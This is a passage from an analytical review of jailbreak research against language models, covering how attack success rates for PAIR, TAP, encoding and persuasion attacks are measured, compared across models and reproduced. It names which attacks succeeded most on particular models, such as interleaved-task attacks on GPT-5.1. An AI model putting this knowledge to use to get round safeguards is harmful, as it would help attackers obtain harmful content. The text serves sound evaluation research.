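The average matters more when an attacker can't know in advance which setting will work, as with a new model. The setting that reached 81% on Mistral-7B succeeded on 1% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, where other settings reached 17%. PAIR was more predictable, because the same template with three rounds was best on both target models.

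The average also depends on which settings the researchers include. If they had added 36 more settings that never worked on Mistral-7B, the average would have halved to 8% and the VSM would have risen to 0.90, without any change to the attack. For PAIR, much of the spread comes from the number of rounds. With three rounds, the three templates averaged 59% on Mistral-7B, which gives a VSM of only 0.14. The one-round and two-round settings give PAIR a smaller budget and are hardly typical of an attack whose inventors allowed up to 90 attempts.

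The bijection results have a more serious problem, because the best setting on all three models leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the target receives a readable request. Six of the 36 settings do this. Among the 30 that encode the request, the best rate on Mistral-7B was 28% and the average was 6%. The 81% may therefore mostly reflect how readily Mistral-7B answers these requests anyway, but Maple and colleagues don't report a success rate for the unmodified requests, which would settle it. Small models may be unable to follow the code, so the low rates for real encodings are weak evidence of how well the attack works on stronger models.

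Union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one template succeeds, needs a similar check, because using three templates also means three times as many attempts. PAIR's three templates together reached 88% on Mistral-7B, while the best one alone reached 69%, and Maple and colleagues conclude from this that the templates complement each other. With three rounds, the templates failed on 47%, 45% and 31% of the requests. If those failures had been independent, all three would have failed on about 7% of the requests, and the union would have been 93%. It was 88%, so the templates succeeded on the same requests somewhat more often than chance would predict. Running the best template three times might have covered just as many requests, but nobody has made that comparison.

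### Luck in the choice of setting and in the sample

Researchers who try many settings on the same requests and report the highest success rate will, on average, overstate it. Suppose 36 settings each have a true success rate of 50%. On 100 requests, chance moves each measured rate by about 5 points in either direction, and the highest of 36 independent measurements will average about 61%. With only 50 requests, it will average about 65%. On new requests, the setting that scored highest would average 50%.

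In practice the effect is usually smaller, because settings tested on the same requests tend to succeed and fail together. Luck also can't explain the gap between 81% and 16%, but it could easily have determined which setting came first, since the runner-up on Mistral-7B reached 80%.

The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of requests and measure the success rate on another. Zou and colleagues did this for their shared suffix, and its success rate was only four percentage points lower on the new requests.

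A rate can be wrong by chance even if the researchers tried only one setting. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, DeepInception succeeded on 16 of 50 requests for Vicuna, or 32%. Treating the 50 as a random sample of all the requests that matter, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad \hat p=0.32,\; n=50,\; z=1.96.$$

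The result is about 21% to 46%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which is slightly wider here, at roughly 20% to 47%. If a rival attack succeeds on 42% of another 50 requests, chance alone could easily produce the ten-point lead.

Both intervals assume that the requests are independent, but many lists contain groups of near-duplicates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, in which $m$ is the average size of a group and $\rho$ the correlation between results within it:

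$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If AdvBench consisted of groups of ten requests with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, its 520 requests would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. This is an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into the exact formula.

Researchers also have to make clear what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't say how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate an interval for the share of prompts (0.3% to 3.1%) but not how often a user would get a harmful response.

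These margins matter most when rates are low. Kaur calculates that researchers need about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 0.5% and 1%. With AdvBench's 520 requests, the chance is 23%. Even if the attack fails on all 520, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.57%.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

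An error in the code or a favourable run can produce a wrong success rate that no reader would notice. The most direct way to check is to run the attack again. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran 30 attacks from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025. One language model planned each implementation from the paper, another wrote the code, and a third checked the code against the plan. The original code was also available for 22 of the attacks, but the other eight had to be implemented from the paper alone.

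They ran each attack on one model that its original paper had targeted, usually GPT-4 or GPT-4o, using that paper's requests, settings and, where possible, judge. On average, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Fourteen were higher, fourteen were lower and two were identical. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, with an average absolute difference of 5.7 points. The table shows six of the 30 attacks.

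| Attack | Target | Published rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62% | 64% |
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 42% |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94% | 86% |
| SCP (harmless text first) | GPT-4 | 91.8% | 80% |
| ISA (reworded intent) | GPT-4.1 | 72% | 56% |
| SATA-MLM (masked words) | GPT-4o | 68% | 88% |

Chance alone can explain differences of this size. If an attack's true success rate is 84%, the average of the published rates here, two independent tests of 50 requests each will differ by about 6 points on average. The average difference was +0.26 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, judging by the spread of the 30 results. If misreporting were widespread, or researchers habitually published only their luckiest run, the new rates should have been well below the old ones on average, but they were about the same.

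The reruns are much weaker evidence on the other complaints. Suppose an attack gives useful help on 40% of requests, but a lenient judge puts the rate at 85%. A faithful rerun with the same judge will give 85% again. It will also repeat the effect of allowing a generous number of attempts, because it allows the same number. Fang and colleagues confirmed only that other people can obtain the published numbers by following the published procedure.

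The agreement was a little weaker than it looks. When a new rate was more than 10 points below the published one, a second coding agent looked for the cause and tried to repair the program. This happened for six attacks and, by Fang and colleagues' account, reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the average difference across all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26, which is still small. Nobody made a similar effort for the four attacks whose new rates were more than 10 points above the published ones. One of these, SATA-MLM, came out 20 points higher partly because the new version retries more reliably, which makes it a stronger attack than the original.

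GPT-4o replaced human judges for three attacks, and the new success rates were 6 points lower, 4.2 points lower and 2 points higher than the published ones. For three other attacks (QueryAttack, RTS-Attack and TrojFill), the printed difference doesn't match the two rates beside it. TrojFill's rates of 97% and 87.5% differ by 9.5 points, but the printed difference is 6.3. The average difference of +0.26 matches the rates, but the average absolute difference of 5.7 matches the printed differences and should be 5.9. Correcting these errors doesn't change the conclusion.

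The experiments also show why a failed rerun is weak evidence against a paper. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. One attack, GTA, scored 49 percentage points lower when the agents had only the text. In another test, replacing only the planning model lowered GTA's success rate from 100% to 46%. Someone who rebuilt GTA from the paper and got 50% might well conclude that the paper had exaggerated, even though the error was in the rebuilt version.

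Of the seven early attacks at the centre of the dispute, only PAIR is among the 30. Fang and colleagues left out attacks that need a model's gradients, so they didn't test GCG.

### Rates that have gone out of date

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge throughout. The averages for five of the models were:

| Target | Average over 30 attacks |
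|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% |

TAP succeeded on 86% of the requests with GPT-4o in the rerun of its original test, but on none with GPT-5.1. The 0% is no evidence that TAP's published rate on GPT-4o was too high, because that would mean a better measurement of the same attack on the same model would have given a lower rate. A rate that was right for an older model becomes out of date when a more resistant model replaces it.

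Researchers therefore need the original model to show that a rate was too high. Llama-2's weights are still available, so Boreiko and colleagues could test GCG and PRS on it years later. Companies change commercial models and eventually withdraw them, which makes the old rates harder, and then impossible, to check.

The averages for the newer models also combine very different results for individual attacks. Six of the 30 attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1, but JAIL-CON-CIT, which interleaves two tasks, succeeded on 94% of the requests. Half of the attacks, including JAIL-CON-CIT, never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one called Mousetrap reached 82%. By contrast, every attack succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

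Maple and colleagues' first measure can describe this pattern if each attack counts as a setting. It is 0.21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.69 for GPT-5.1 and 0.89 for GPT-OSS-120B. For the newer models, the average across attacks is therefore a much worse guide to what a well-informed attacker could achieve. Someone attacking GPT-5.1 would choose the attack that works 94% of the time, well above the average of 29.5%.

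Each attack used the settings from its own paper, and most of those papers had used older models. An attacker who adjusted TAP to GPT-5.1 might do better than 0%, as redesigned attacks did against perplexity filters. Fang and colleagues also found that PAIR and GTA use far more tokens per request than several attacks with competitive success rates, so the results are a fairer comparison of models than of attacks.

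### Rates on models from 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, has the largest set of figures for newer models. Franco tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The TAP attack could refine its prompts for up to three rounds, and PAIR could run eight parallel searches of up to 12 rounds each. PAP, a persuasion attack, sent one rewritten request without feedback. Franco also tried six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play, once each on every request.

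A response counted as a success only if an automatic scorer flagged it as a possible success during the attack and at least four of five models, each from a different company, then classified it as harmful.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, per attempt | 0.2% | under 0.1% | not run |

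The PAIR rates cover only part of the list, and a different part for each model. Even so, all these rates are far below the 88% that PAIR once reached on Vicuna-13B. The newer models are safer, but the requests are also different and the judge is stricter, so the gap doesn't measure progress in safety training alone.

Averages over so many requests also hide the categories where a model is more vulnerable. For requests about psychological manipulation, TAP and the persuasion attack together succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest overall attack success rate of the three models but the highest for misinformation, at 21.7%.

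Because Franco kept every judge's verdict, readers can see how much the counting rule matters. These are the combined rates for TAP and the persuasion attack:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

With 15,652 attacks per model, sampling error is less than half a percentage point. Changing the rule shifts the rate for Opus 4.8 by nine points and reverses its ranking relative to Fable 5.1. Most of the drop at the last step probably comes from one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which labeled only 20% of the flagged responses harmful. The other four judges each labeled between 58% and 67% of them harmful.

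Franco regards the rates as lower bounds, because the panel never saw successes that the first scorer missed. The rates could still be too high if four judges often counted the same harmless response as a success. Small manual checks found no sign of this, but nobody has checked the verdicts on a large scale.

Unanswered requests complicate the comparison between models. Fable 5 returned some text in only 56% of cases, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among answered cases, TAP's success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from not replying.

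That explanation of the gap is reasonable, but it doesn't make the higher figure the better estimate of an attacker's success, because an attacker who gets no reply has failed. The answered requests may also have been milder, which would make it hard to compare the models on them. The more important uncertainty is whether all the empty replies came from the model's safety training. If some resulted from technical failures, the rate for Fable 5 would be too low.

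The comparison with Fable 5.1 has another weakness, because Franco used a newer helper model to attack it. Franco argues that a stronger helper should raise all attacks' success rates by roughly the same factor, but the persuasion attack's rate was 18 times as high on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while TAP's was less than twice as high. However, the persuasion attack depends on a single well-written message, so a stronger helper could improve it more than it improves TAP, which gets several tries. Rerunning the attacks on Fable 5 with the newer helper would show how much of the increase came from the helper. Until then, the claim that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5 is plausible but unproven.

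Researchers also have to make sure that the answers come from the model they name. SecurityWeek reports that when someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and said that some of the outputs had not come from that model, and that the genuine ones contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an interest in reaching this conclusion, but others can easily check which model produced the outputs if researchers publish complete logs of their requests.

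Developers often publish figures without the details needed to interpret them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every response that wasn't a refusal counted as a successful attack, the attack success rates would be 8.5% and 41%. These rates can't be compared with Franco's because the announcement doesn't name the judge or give the number of attempts.

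One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the earlier models look worse than they would on ordinary traffic. It also favours Astra, because the attackers had tailored the prompts to its predecessors' weaknesses. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* describes this as letting Astra "move last". Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which guards against memorized defences but does not remove this advantage.

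OpenAI's second test is a better measure of what a persistent attacker could do, because the attackers respond to Astra's answers over several turns. Astra counts as passing on a request only if it avoids harmful help in all $n$ attempts, so the published pass rate is 1 minus the attackers' best-of-$n$ success rate. Astra did better than earlier models here, but according to the commentary its worst-case pass rate is still far from 100%. For both tests, OpenAI switched off the additional filters that protect the public product, so the attackers' success rates are probably higher than users of the product would achieve.

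The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the institute eventually broke every system it tested, so a final success rate would be 100% for all of them and would not distinguish between them. The time required varied widely, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations, which is probably the same result.

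The time needed to break a model also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies gives 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

Expert hours reflect the effort behind an attack better than a query count does, but they depend on who the experts are. Testers who have already broken one generation of models bring that experience to the next, so the increase in time may understate how much harder the newer model is for a beginner to break. Expert hours also measure only the time needed to find a jailbreak first. Once someone has published a working one, other attackers can copy it in minutes, until the developer blocks it.
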